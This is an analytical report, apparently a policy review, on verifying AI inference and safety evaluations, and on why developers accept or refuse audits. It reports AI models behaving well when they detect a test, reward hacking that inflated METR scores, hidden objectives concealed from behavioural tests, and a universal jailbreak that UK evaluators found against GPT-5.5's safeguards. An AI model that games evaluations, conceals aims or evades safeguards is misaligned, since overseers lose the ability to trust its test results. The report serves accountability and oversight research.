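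More detailed outputs reveal much smaller changes. In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) hid three test tokens in each prompt and compared the model's scores for every possible next token with stored values. Ordinary GPU noise moved the scores by a total of at most 11. One step of fine-tuning on one example moved them by at least 471, and compression to 8 bits moved them by at least 3,499. The method requires that the weights are public and that encryption stops the provider from recognising the test tokens.

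These tests are best at catching resellers and careless hosts. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* describes a geometric pattern in a model's output probabilities that is practically impossible to imitate without the model's parameters. This protects customers from impostors, but not from the developer, which has the parameters. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) considers a provider that fine-tunes a weak model to pass fingerprint tests. Passing an outside test is therefore weak evidence that a developer who expects the test is using the audited model.

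### Undeclared models and edited replies

All these methods start from a reply that someone has declared or received. A developer could run a second model on other machines, for its own staff or a secret customer, and leave it out of the log. Checking every logged reply would not reveal that model. Accounting for all of a company's computing power is meant to reveal such hidden use, and Brundage and colleagues require it for their two highest assurance levels.

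*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes recording all the traffic in and out of a cluster of AI chips. This gives an auditor raw evidence about the declared machines, but the proposal doesn't cover undeclared ones. Rounding differences could help expose hidden work on a declared machine, because extra requests in a batch often change the last digits of the other results. In Cankaya's tests, though, this effect disappeared when the model was reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. *AViD Workshop 2026* mentions a proposal by Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND to make data centres prove what their chips' memory contains, or that they have erased it. If that memory is full of declared data, the chip has no room for another model.

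Replies can also change after they leave the enclave. A content filter may remove a paragraph, or a reseller may substitute its own text. The signature will then no longer match the reply, but the customer will notice only if the signature arrives with the reply and their software checks it. Many products edit replies for good reasons, such as hiding the model's reasoning or adding links, and those edited replies would fail the same check. To prevent that, the developer would have to move the editing into the enclave or sign the text again after each stage.

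### What developers offered in late 2026

On April 2, 2026, Anthropic committed to building a prototype of provable inference by September 30, according to *Previous goals*, its archive of safety targets. The prototype was meant for internal security, because Anthropic feared that very sophisticated attackers might break in and modify its models after training, either to sabotage its work or to make the models serve the attackers' goals.

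Anthropic considers the goal met. According to an October 19 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the prototype runs on production inference and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. The company also began signing all its internal token traffic, which exposed one rare and harmless fault. It has renamed the project from "provable inference" to "inference verification" because it thinks several methods can protect the token stream and the old name suggests too narrow an approach.

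This improves Anthropic's own security, but it doesn't yet help an outside auditor. The update doesn't include an error rate or the share of traffic covered, and it offers no way for a customer to check a reply. A system that protects Anthropic from intruders can still leave the company in control of the keys and records, but an auditor would need evidence that the company couldn't alter.

Commercial services had got further with enclaves, mainly to keep customers' prompts private. Miller reports that OpenAI said in November it was testing private inference, which Phala, NEAR AI and Venice already sold. Such companies handled at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that pass through OpenRouter each day. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that the Canadian developer Cohere had added enclave protection to a business product and planned to publish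 the software that runs it, so that independent auditors could confirm that it doesn't log or leak data.

Privacy services like these already have most of the parts needed to identify a model, since their enclaves can hash the weights as well as the software. The developer would still have to publish the audited model's hash and include it in the signed evidence. However, Ansari examined 20 mechanisms for governing AI in use and found none that would be adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state.

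## How much should a verified result raise confidence that a model is safe?

Suppose an auditor has a signed record that the weights now serving customers scored 31% on a fixed list of secret questions, below a danger threshold of 50%. The record proves the score, but the score is evidence of safety only if the questions are a good test for danger, which the signature can't establish.

The certificates are narrow. One from Imamura's auditing enclave, for example, doesn't show that the checks were the right ones. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, points out that a benchmark can give the same score every time and still leave out much of what it should measure. The results of a bioweapons test with no questions about growing a pathogen would be misleading, even though they could be repeated and verified.

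Faults in the test software are harder to spot. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined their own audits of five safety benchmarks on two open-weight models. They identified five kinds of software fault that could produce a conclusion without leaving a trace in the reported numbers. After they applied a six-point check, none of their results was strong enough to count as confirmed, yet an enclave would have signed all of them. This was a small case study.

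### A true proof that invites a false conclusion

AI agents are models that carry out tasks with tools such as web search. Many run with a guardrail, a program that blocks harmful requests or replies, but users have to take the developer's word that it is on. Jin, Duan and colleagues built a system that proves the guardrail is on, which they describe in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026).

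The developer's private agent runs in an enclave, inside a public program that contains the guardrail and handles all the agent's input and output. For each reply, the hardware signs a hash of that program and a hash of the reply, and the user can check both. The researchers tried changing a line of the guardrail's code, a byte of the signed statement and the reply, and the check caught all 210 attempts. Replies took 25–38% longer, which is tolerable for a chatbot.

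The proof is sound, but it proves only that the guardrail ran. One of the guardrails in the experiment, Llama Guard 3, caught 54% of the unsafe examples in a standard dataset, and 41% of its warnings were false alarms. Suppose one message in ten is unsafe. The guardrail lets through 89% of the safe messages and 46% of the unsafe ones, so about 5% of what gets through is unsafe. A user who sees a valid proof should therefore conclude that the risk has roughly halved, but should not assume that the message is safe.

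The guardrail has to be public so that users can check its hash. A dishonest developer can therefore test different wordings against it until one gets past. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users while presenting a valid proof.

The trial also had narrower gaps. The proof covered the program that called Llama Guard but not Llama Guard itself, which ran on an outside service. In a demonstration on the messaging app Telegram, the signed statement covered the agent's reply but not the user's question, so someone could present a signed "yes, that is safe" as the answer to a different question.

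The paper warns against advertising a proof of guardrail as a proof of safety. It recommends that users accept proofs only for guardrails that experts consider best practice, since most users can't judge a guardrail themselves. Experts would have to test guardrails to make that judgement, which is the same problem as before.

### How far should a pass move a careful reader?

The answer depends on how often an unsafe model would get the same report. The numbers in this example are invented for illustration.

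Suppose 7,000 of 10,000 models are safe. Safe models pass the test 95% of the time, and unsafe models pass it 20% of the time. Developers report 30% of all failures as passes.

- Of the 7,000 safe models, 6,650 pass and 350 fail. Developers report 105 of the failures as passes, which makes 6,755 reported passes.
- Of the 3,000 unsafe models, 600 pass and 2,400 fail. Developers report 720 of the failures as passes, which makes 1,320 reported passes.

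The chance that a model with a reported pass is safe is therefore

6,755 ÷ (6,755 + 1,320) ≈ 84%

If verification removes all the false reports, only the real passes remain:

6,650 ÷ (6,650 + 600) ≈ 92%

Now suppose that nobody verifies anything, but access to the model's internals improves the test so that it misses only 5% of unsafe models. Then 150 unsafe models pass, and developers report 855 of the other 2,850 as passes:

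6,755 ÷ (6,755 + 1,005) ≈ 87%

With both the better test and verification, the figure is 6,650 ÷ (6,650 + 150), or about 98%.

| | Test misses 20% of unsafe models | Test misses 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified pass | 84% | 87% |
| Verified pass | 92% | 98% |

The effect is clearer in the remaining risk, which starts at 16%. Verification alone cuts it to 8% and the better test alone to 13%, but together they cut it to 2%.

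A better test and verification are complements because an unsafe model can get a reported pass in two ways: the test misses it, or the test catches it and the developer reports a pass anyway. The better test catches 450 more unsafe models, but developers still report 135 of those as passes. Without verification, even a perfect test would give only 88% confidence that a model reported as passing is safe, because developers would report 900 of the 3,000 unsafe models as passes. Verification alone doesn't catch the 600 unsafe models that the ordinary test misses.

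The 30% covers fraud as well as honest mistakes, such as a misconfigured evaluation or a score from the wrong version of the model. Outsiders can't observe the true rate, so in practice the figure is the relying party's estimate. Verification would most help an honest developer that nobody trusts, because without it, a pass earns that developer no more credit than it would earn a dishonest one.

### When verification adds almost nothing

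Each row below changes one assumption in the example and keeps the rest.

| Change | Unverified pass | Verified pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 92% |
| Developers misreport 2% of failures | 91% | 92% |
| The test misses 90% of unsafe models | 71% | 71% |
| Unsafe models pass as often as safe ones | 70% | 70% |
| 99% of models are safe to begin with | 99.5% | 99.8% |

If the relying party already has good reason to trust the developer's reports, verification adds little. If the test is very poor, a pass is almost no evidence of safety, whether or not anyone verifies it. In the last row, verification raises confidence only slightly, but it cuts the remaining risk from about 1 in 220 to 1 in 470. That could justify the cost if an unsafe model might cause a catastrophe.

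The fourth row could describe a model that recognises tests. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) starts from even odds that a model is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developer did not intend. If a misaligned model misbehaved on a random 1% of inputs, about 1,000 clean tests would bring the odds below 1 in 20,000. But if it behaves well whenever it detects a test, a clean record is equally likely whether or not the model is misaligned, so verifying all 1,000 results would leave the odds even.

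According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Apollo Research found that Claude 4.6 often wrote that it might be in an evaluation. Apollo therefore concluded that its tests could not offer reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

Rare harms are hard to assess through testing, even when the model isn't strategic. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares a model that does something harmful once in 1,000 attempts with one that does it once in 2,000. Seeing no harm in 520 attempts is only about 1.3 times as likely with the safer model. Someone who was 70% sure of having the safer model should therefore move to about 75%, even assuming the report of 520 harmless attempts is true.

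### Results depend on the tools and budget

A test's miss rate also depends on how the evaluator runs it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) explains how much results vary with the "harness", the set of prompts, tools, memory and retry rules that lets a model work through a long task. In one example, when the UK AI Security Institute tested models on simulated cyberattacks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI recommends describing such a score as performance at that budget, since the model could probably do better with more tokens.

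Scoring rules matter as much. METR, a research group, estimates the length of the tasks AI agents can complete, measured by the time a human would need. Its first estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the task or the scoring instead of doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. For the later GPT-5.6 Sol, one scoring method raised the estimate above 270 hours, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. METR did not consider any of its three estimates for that model robust.

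OpenAI wants evaluation reports to state the tools, the budget, the harness and the checks for reward hacking. An enclave could confirm most of these details by hashing the settings along with the questions. That would stop a developer from misdescribing the set-up, but not from choosing a weak one. A developer that wanted a low score on a cyberattack test could set the budget at 10 million tokens. The score would be accurate and the certificate valid, but a reader who didn't know that a larger budget could raise the score would still be misled.

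An auditor therefore has to decide whether the set-up suits the claim. The playbook separates claims about what a model can do, how well its safeguards resist attack, and how it compares with other models. Comparing models requires the same budget, scoring and set of harnesses for each one, while a claim about what a model can do requires the strongest realistic set-up. A verified score from a standard harness might be fair for ranking models but still be far below what a skilled attacker could achieve.

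OpenAI has a stake in how its models are evaluated, and it asks evaluators to test them with at least its own coding tool, Codex. But its main advice is to test models harder, which tends to make them look more dangerous, so that advice is hard to dismiss as self-serving.

### Choosing which results to publish

A developer can also mislead with valid proofs by publishing only those of favourable results. Suppose it runs five tests, each of which independently misses 20% of unsafe models, and publishes one pass with a valid proof. An unsafe model passes at least one of the five with probability 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 67%, and a safe model almost always does. A reader who was 70% confident that the model was safe, and who knew about this selection, should be only 78% confident after seeing the proof, compared with 84% after an unverified report of a single test.

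Carro, Burnell and colleagues complain in *PREP-Eval* that developers say little in their reports about why they chose particular benchmarks or whether they ran others. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, notes that companies have sometimes compared their models with competitors' outdated scores.

Medicine had a similar problem. Drug companies had an incentive to show that their products worked, and evidence of side effects often went unpublished. Most jurisdictions now require companies to register the methods and analysis plan of a clinical trial in advance. Carro and colleagues propose that AI evaluators likewise register their goals, design and plan before running a test, and then explain any departure from the plan.

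If the developer in the example had registered one test and passed it, a verified result would give the full 92% confidence. If it had registered all five tests and passed them, confidence would exceed 99.9%. The second figure is too high, because real tests tend to miss the same problems, so an unsafe model that passes one is more likely to pass the others.

Registration also burdens honest developers. A safe model that passes each test 95% of the time would fail at least one of five tests about 23% of the time, so developers would regularly have to publish and explain failures by safe models. Reed and colleagues suggest a milder version, in which a developer says in advance what kind of results would signal a substantial increase in risk, without committing to fixed thresholds. This gives the developer more room to explain away a bad result, but readers could at least see it doing so.

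Commitments make registration easy to enforce. The developer or auditor publishes a hash of the test plan, which includes the test list, settings, pass marks and model version, and a transparency log shows that the hash came before the results. If the plan lists five tests and only four results appear, anyone who can see the plan knows that one is missing.

A developer could undermine registration by running many tests privately and registering only those it has already passed. Registration therefore works best when the developer has no copy of the test, as in a double-blind evaluation. It also helps if someone else sets the pass mark and controls publication. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) proposes a pilot in which an independent body sets minimum thresholds beforehand and the verifier publishes the outcome, whatever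 it is. A broader audit could also catch some selective reporting. Brundage and colleagues expect audits at AAL-2 and above to detect cherry-picked results.

### Which claims can computation check?

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) separates descriptive claims ("the model scored 31%") from normative ones ("the model is safe enough"). Computation is good at checking descriptive claims. The table lists claims roughly in order, from those computation can check best to those it can hardly check at all.

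| Claim | What computation can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model scored 31% on this test | Nearly everything | Whether the test and the marking are any good |
| Customers use the model that took the test | Most of it, if the checks cover real traffic and the full configuration | Special treatment of a few users |
| Training used less than a stated amount of computing power | Most of it in principle, for declared machines | Work on undeclared machines |
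| The safeguards withstand skilled attackers | That the safeguards ran and that particular attacks failed | Attacks that nobody tried |
| The model has no hidden aims | The results of particular tests and probes | Aims that those methods miss |
| Staff follow the safety policy | That certain records exist and nobody has altered them | What people did off the record |
| The company has no undisclosed dangerous models | Very little | Almost everything |
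| The remaining risk is acceptable | Nothing | The whole judgement |

Even verified claims need interpretation. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note that after proving that a training run stayed under a computing limit, or that a model scored below a threshold, someone would still need a separate analysis of whether that limit or threshold addresses the danger.

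Safeguards are in the middle because their strength depends on the attacker. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that worked across all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex to build a harness that applied the pattern automatically. A certificate showing that the same safeguards had resisted simpler prompts could have been accurate and still given little reason to believe the model was safe.

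Hidden objectives are even harder to rule out. Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability but can't show that it lacks a hidden objective, because the model could conceal it during the test. They want auditors to add evidence from the model's internals, but admit that the methods for gathering it are not yet mature enough to settle the question.

Undisclosed models are the biggest problem for a purely technical scheme, because they can run on machines outside it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* explains that a cheat will choose whichever violation the verifier is least likely to catch. If an auditor has a 99% chance of catching a false score but only a 10% chance of finding a secret model, a developer who wants to cheat will use a secret model, and getting better at catching false scores won't help.

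People may be more useful than computers for checking these claims. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think whistleblowers and staff interviews could show whether a company keeps even loosely defined safety commitments, which most technical methods can't check. Baker and colleagues agree that whistleblower programmes would be relatively simple to set up, but call the programmes' effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

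The last row is a value judgement, so it matters who makes it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises a US government scheme in which one agency's director both sets the standard for identifying the most capable models and decides which models meet it, because nobody outside could catch an error. Developers have a similar double role when they set their own danger thresholds and then report that their models are below them.

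Vishwarupe and colleagues found that outsiders are often least able to reproduce the most consequential claims. Verifiable computation would not reverse this, since it mainly improves the evidence for claims that were already easier to check. They recommend narrowing each claim to what the evidence supports. A developer would write that the model version with a given hash scored 31% on a given test, at a given budget and with its filters off, instead of writing "our model is safe". The narrower claim is less reassuring, but a relying party could decide how to act on it.

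### Verification first, or better tests first?

Supporters of verification see it as a precondition for trust. Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more information can't be enough, because some details should stay confidential and others take an expert to interpret. They also think outsiders are right to doubt companies that check their own work, given the record of self-policing in other industries. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* reports that Anthropic took a similar position in June 2026, writing that "self-assessment is not enough". Fathom has a stake in the argument because it promotes a system of licensed independent verifiers, but the illustrative example supports the argument. If readers suspect that developers misreport 30% of failures, even a perfect test can't raise their confidence that the model is safe above 88%.

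Fathom also wants much more than proof that a developer's own test results are genuine. It compares its proposal to an independent crash test and expects verifiers to examine models with their own tools and methods.

Others think the main obstacle is the science of evaluation. Scher and Thiergart describe securing evaluations as a set of mostly narrow technical problems, but making them effective as a complex, long-term scientific task. Evaluators still have to work out which dangers to look for, how to measure them and how to bring out a model's full abilities. Scher and Thiergart suspect that, for sufficiently advanced AI, it may be impossible to prove that a test has brought out those abilities.

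Verification can also make a weak test look stronger than it is. In the example where the test misses 90% of unsafe models, a verified pass justifies 71% confidence that the model is safe. A regulator who saw a cryptographic certificate and assumed the test was good might be 98% confident, and would have been better off with an unsigned report that was clearly weak evidence.

How much a verified result should raise confidence depends on the claim. Epoch AI found that poor performance on a biology test is a good sign of low risk, so the main doubts about a low score are whether the developer tested the right model, tried hard enough to draw out its abilities, and reported the score honestly. Verification could remove much of that doubt. For a claim that a model has no hidden aims, the main doubt is whether the test can detect them, and money would do more good in research on evaluations than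 in verification.

The unfinished science of safety testing isn't a good reason to delay verification, because some verification tools already exist, and better tests and verification each make the other more valuable. Signed records could also help improve the tests. If a model passed a test and later caused harm, researchers would know exactly which model version, questions, tools and budget the test had used, and could start fixing it from there.

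## Why would a developer accept verification, and why would it refuse?

An outsider can run a verified test on a closed model only if the developer agrees, and so far developers have mostly been free to refuse. Since 1970, economists have studied the similar question of when a seller who knows a product's quality will let buyers check it. In theory, most sellers should agree if checks are cheap and reliable, but this prediction depends on conditions that the AI industry only partly meets.

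### Why silence can be bad news

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars as an example. Suppose half the cars on sale are worth $10,000 and half are worth $4,000, but only the owners know which is which. A buyer will pay about $7,000 for a car picked at random. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only the bad cars remain on the market.

Brundage and colleagues see a similar danger in AI. A careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one while spending less on safety. If customers can't tell the two apart, the careful developer earns nothing for the extra expense.

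*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) showed that this problem can disappear when sellers can prove what they know. In Milgrom's model, a salesman may withhold facts but can't lie, because the buyer can check whatever he reports. The seller of the best product discloses its quality so that buyers don't take it for an average one. Buyers then think less of the sellers who are still silent, so the seller of the second-best product discloses too, and so on down to the worst. Buyers end up assuming that a seller withholds information only if it is very unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism".

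An ordinary safety report can't start this process because readers can't check it and a careless developer can publish one that looks just as good. Verification would make it harder for a developer to invent results, though it could still hide unfavorable ones.

### What a cheaper check would change

Milgrom assumed that disclosure costs nothing. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of this research, explains that when disclosure does cost something, only sellers above a certain quality disclose.

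Suppose developers' safety quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Customers pay one unit for each unit of quality they expect, and a verified disclosure costs the developer c units. If every developer below some level t stays silent, customers will expect a silent developer to have a quality of t/2, the average of that group. A developer at exactly t earns t − c by disclosing and t/2 by staying silent. It has no preference when

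t − c = t/2, or t = 2c

Every developer below 2c therefore stays silent.

| Cost of disclosure | Developers who stay silent | What customers expect of a silent developer |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 50 |
| 30 | 60% | 30 |
| 10 | 20% | 10 |
| 0 | Almost none | 0 |

Cutting the cost from 30 to 10 shrinks the silent group from 60% to 20%. This is the best argument that secure access could change developers' behaviour. A developer in the middle of the range comes forward because staying silent now hurts it more, not because it has become more public-spirited.

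The example also shows which developers would resist verification. When the cost is 30, a developer with a quality of 25 earns 30 by staying silent, because customers can't distinguish it from better developers that are also silent. When the cost falls to 10, the same developer discloses and earns only 15. The lower cost leaves every developer with a quality below 40 worse off, so they have a reason to oppose cheap verification as well as a reason not to volunteer for it.

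### Do the assumptions hold for AI?

Sellers often stay silent about quality even when they could disclose it cheaply. Health inspectors already produce reports on restaurants, and posting one in the window costs almost nothing, but Dranove and Jin note that restaurants usually haven't done so until a law required it. The two list eight assumptions behind the theory that sellers will disclose voluntarily. For AI, the four conditions that matter most are that developers know how risky their models are, outsiders know who is able to disclose, customers pay for safety, and results are comparable.

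#### Do developers know their own risk?

Developers know only part of what outside testing would find. Brundage and colleagues report that government institutes in Britain and the United States found safety problems before release, which developers then fixed. Presumably the developers hadn't known about them or understood how serious they were.

Dranove and Jin describe research showing that sellers may investigate less if they must disclose everything they learn and learning is costly. Their example is a drug company that runs fewer studies of side effects. A developer that expected to publish every result might likewise decide against an expensive search for hidden aims in its model.

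#### Can outsiders tell who could have disclosed?

A developer's silence is suspicious only if the developer had something to disclose. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) builds on a 1985 model by Dye in which some sellers don't know the quality of their own goods, and explains that sellers who know their quality is low can hide among those who don't know.

The same reasoning applies to developers who lack the means to prove anything. Suppose that disclosure is free but only 50 of 100 developers are able to do it. The other 50 are silent whatever their quality, which averages 50. About 21 developers who could disclose join them, and these have qualities from 0 to 41. The average for the whole silent group is

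(50 × 50 + 20.7 × 20.7) ÷ 70.7 ≈ 41

so a developer below 41 does better by staying silent. Even with no cost at all, about 41% of the developers who could come forward don't.

Developers of very large models can currently say, with some justification, that the tools for double-blind tests of those models aren't ready. The Gemini pilot used a small model on one GPU. If one company completed such a test on its flagship model, its rivals' excuse would become less believable, which would put pressure on them even if the company's own result was unimpressive. In the example, if only 10% of developers were unable to disclose, the share of the remaining developers that stay silent would fall from 41% to 24%.

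#### Do customers pay for safety?

If customers pay only a quarter of a unit for each unit of safety, the threshold in the first example rises from 2c to 8c. At a cost of 10, the share of developers who stay silent rises from 20% to 80%. Weak demand can therefore outweigh the benefit of cheaper technology.

A 2026 episode shows what business customers do press for. Anthropic had promised some organisations "zero data retention" for prompts and replies, but on June 9 it began keeping this data for 30 days for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives a safety reason for the change: the most sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each request and then discards it will miss the pattern.

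Customers objected, especially in regulated industries. Kerner cites reports that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models after the change. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes OpenAI's competing system, which looks for misuse across related requests and sends the company only a narrow warning signal. In September, Anthropic announced a replacement developed with more than 100 customers. Customers' data can stay in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys, and warnings go to their own staff.

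Business customers got a leading developer to redesign a safety measure in about three months to protect their own data. This doesn't show that they were indifferent to safety, since Anthropic says they generally understood the measure's value. But a bank suffers if its own records leak, whereas if someone uses a model to make a biological weapon, the bank suffers no more for having bought that model than if it had bought another.

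Anthropic conceded less to customers with less bargaining power. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that the June policy still applies to non-enterprise subscribers who use these models, and that businesses provide most of Anthropic's revenue. The general public, who are most exposed to a catastrophic misuse of AI, have even less influence over a developer's terms.

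#### Can customers compare the results?

The basic theory treats quality as a single number that everyone understands. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the available facts, in which case the salesman reports the most favourable ones.

Suppose a developer has run 20 tests, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and readers will look at only five. If it reports the best five, they will average about 86, although the average of all 20 is 50. Milgrom's buyer avoids being misled by assuming that every unreported result is no better than the worst reported one, but a reader can do this only if they know that the other 15 tests exist.

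If developers sell safety on a few measured qualities, they may also neglect the rest. Dranove and Jin describe a theory in which firms improve whatever they must disclose and cut back elsewhere. For example, a developer whose customers compared only refusal rates might put less work into protecting its model weights from theft.

In Asseyer and Weksler's model, a regulator who wants the market to learn as much as possible prefers a less precise certificate, because more sellers will apply for it. If that holds for AI, the public could learn more from a modest audit that every frontier developer accepts than from a thorough one that only the most confident developer accepts. This compromise is less attractive when the imprecise test might miss a catastrophic danger.

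### Selling privacy to businesses

Developers' reasons for accepting verification are easiest to see where they already spend money on it. On November 25, 2026, OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the service runs in attested enclaves, so even OpenAI's engineers are not supposed to be able to read prompts and replies. The company is adding capacity for a wider release but has given no date.

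OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a commercial reason when he said that stronger privacy would make frontier AI useful for more work. Hospitals, banks and law firms have often been unable to send their records to an outside AI provider. *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI hasn't published a price for its private inference feature, and predicts that such features could soon become a condition for winning business customers.

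Cohere released its version in September at no extra charge. It runs each customer's model on dedicated machines with protected processors and GPUs. According to Kerner, every reply comes with a report that lets the customer check the hardware, software and security policies. When a machine starts, an Intel service also confirms that it matches the approved configuration. Kerner could not establish whether full verification happens at every request or only at start-up. The difference would matter to an auditor, who needs a recent attestation.

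Consumer technology companies have moved the same way. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* notes that Apple, Google and Meta all run such systems. It also mentions a copyright lawsuit in which a court compelled OpenAI to produce 20 million user chats. A company that can't read its customers' conversations would have less to hand over in such a case, so developers have a legal as well as a commercial motive for using enclaves.

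These products verify only that the customer's data stays private, but they are good evidence of what developers will accept to make verification possible. When customers wanted it enough, developers have been willing to buy the hardware, rewrite some of their software and let outsiders check attestations. Tetali, who leads OpenAI's private-computing team, argues in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such technology gives stronger and more auditable guarantees than a company policy can. Tetali also lists remaining problems, including how to handle appeals, incidents and software updates.

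### Protection from thieves and insiders

Verification also helps a developer defend itself. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* gives two reasons for running models in enclaves: securing the weights and protecting users' privacy. In its design, a small program called a loader decrypts the weights and passes them to the AI chips. The loader accepts only code signed by a server that requires review by several engineers. A separate key server releases the decryption keys only after checking the loader's attestation. Someone who stole the encrypted weights would still need the keys, and a single rogue employee couldn't run unreviewed code on the weights.

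Anthropic called this early research, but it later built its prototype of inference verification because it feared intruders. This motive is strong because a stolen model costs its owner a great deal of money, and the developer keeps the whole benefit of preventing the theft. The benefits of a more trustworthy safety report go largely to other people.

This kind of verification convinces only the company itself, not outside auditors, because whoever runs the key server decides which software counts as trustworthy. Anthropic says it is exploring ways for other parties to validate the code and run independent key servers. That would bring the system much closer to an outside audit than stronger encryption would.

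### Insurers, investors and courts

In theory, insurers should want verified results because they pay when things go wrong. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers have begun to exclude harms caused by AI from their policies, while others sell cover designed for them. The researchers think audits could give insurers the data they need to set prices, and cite a proposed underwriting standard from the AI Underwriting Company, where two of them work. With data from audits, an insurer could offer better terms to businesses that use audited models.

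An insurance discount could pay for an ordinary audit. If a developer paid $10 million a year for insurance and an audit earned it a 5% discount, it would save $500,000, roughly the cost of the most limited kind of company audit. But these figures are invented, and Brundage and colleagues give no example of a frontier developer that has earned such a discount. They also think insurance suits everyday risks from using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Outsiders most need verified evidence about the development risks.

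An audit could reveal a problem to investors before it became an expensive scandal. Brundage and colleagues note that investors are increasingly interested in AI risks and that one company's accident can set back a whole industry, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power. A developer could benefit from audits of its competitors for the same reason. These arguments are reasonable, but they aren't evidence that any investor has made funding conditional on a verified safety result.

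A good audit might also help a developer in court. Nobody yet knows exactly what standard of care judges will expect of AI companies, and a record of independent checks would show that the developer took reasonable precautions before any harm occurred. Brundage, whose institute carries out audits, has an interest in this argument, but it is still plausible for developers that expect to pass.

### Knowing what rivals are doing

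A developer may be willing to slow down for safety only if its competitors do too. Suppose two developers each choose whether to slow down or race. If both slow down, each gets 3 points, and if both race, each gets 1. A developer that slows down alone gets nothing while its rival gets 2. If p is the chance that the rival slows down, slowing down earns 3p on average and racing earns

2p + 1 × (1 − p) = p + 1

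A developer does better by slowing down if the chance that its rival will also slow down is above 50%. If it thought the chance was only 30%, it would race, even though both developers would prefer to slow down together. Reliable evidence about the rival could change its decision.

Evidence alone wouldn't be enough if racing against a slower rival were worth 4 points instead of 2. If p is the probability that the rival slows down, racing would then be worth 3p + 1 on average, which is always more than the 3p from slowing down. Verification could still help, but only if a developer that broke the agreement faced consequences, such as its rival finding out and speeding up again.

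In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo reports that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on July 28, 2026, to support tools for deliberately pacing the automated development of AI. Amodo, a hardware firm that builds such tools, says rivals might want to check claims such as that a set of chips is only running models and not training them, or that the model a company uses for its own AI research has passed certain tests.

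In one current pilot, Amodo is recording network traffic on a rack of Nvidia chips and recomputing samples of the chips' work. In another, the start-up Lucid Computing is letting a government-funded team attack verification equipment in a research cluster. That team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures.

The July request is weaker evidence than a product launch, since asking a government to support research requires very little of a developer. But developers have a reason to want high standards of verification, because they want assurance about their rivals. A developer may prefer a lenient checker when proving its own safety, but it wants a strict one when relying on a competitor's proof, and it will probably have to accept the same checks itself.

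### What developers protect by refusing

#### Secrets

Of the reasons to refuse verification, enclaves most directly address the fear of leaks. But developers also have to expose or restrict the software around the model, and Google found this too much work for some of its code in the Gemini pilot.

#### Time

Delaying a model's release may cost a developer more than the audit. Suppose a new model would earn $5 million a day and an audit delayed its release by three weeks. The developer would postpone $105 million of revenue, more than 100 times the price of the most limited company audit. Much of that revenue would arrive later, but some customers might choose a rival that launched first.

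Brundage and colleagues describe how commercial deadlines pressure companies' safety teams to narrow their checks or approve a model early. An outside auditor who could block a release would face the same deadlines with less inside knowledge. Most of the time goes on human work, as it did in the pilots, so a developer could save much of that time by agreeing on terms once and reusing the approved code for every new model.

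#### Engineering work

Not every AI chip fully supports confidential computing, as Anthropic points out, so a developer may have to move its model to different hardware or build workarounds. Inference systems also change often, and each change could alter the software's hash and require a new approval. Engineers who do this work aren't improving the product, unless customers want the same protection.

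#### Legal exposure

An audit can create evidence against the company that paid for it. Suppose an auditor reports that a safeguard fails against 5% of attacks, the developer releases the model anyway, and someone later exploits that weakness to cause harm. The victims' lawyer would have a dated document showing that the company knew. If the finding were also in a public log, the company couldn't quietly revise it. The same kind of record would help a developer that passed, but one that expects a bad result may prefer not to be audited.

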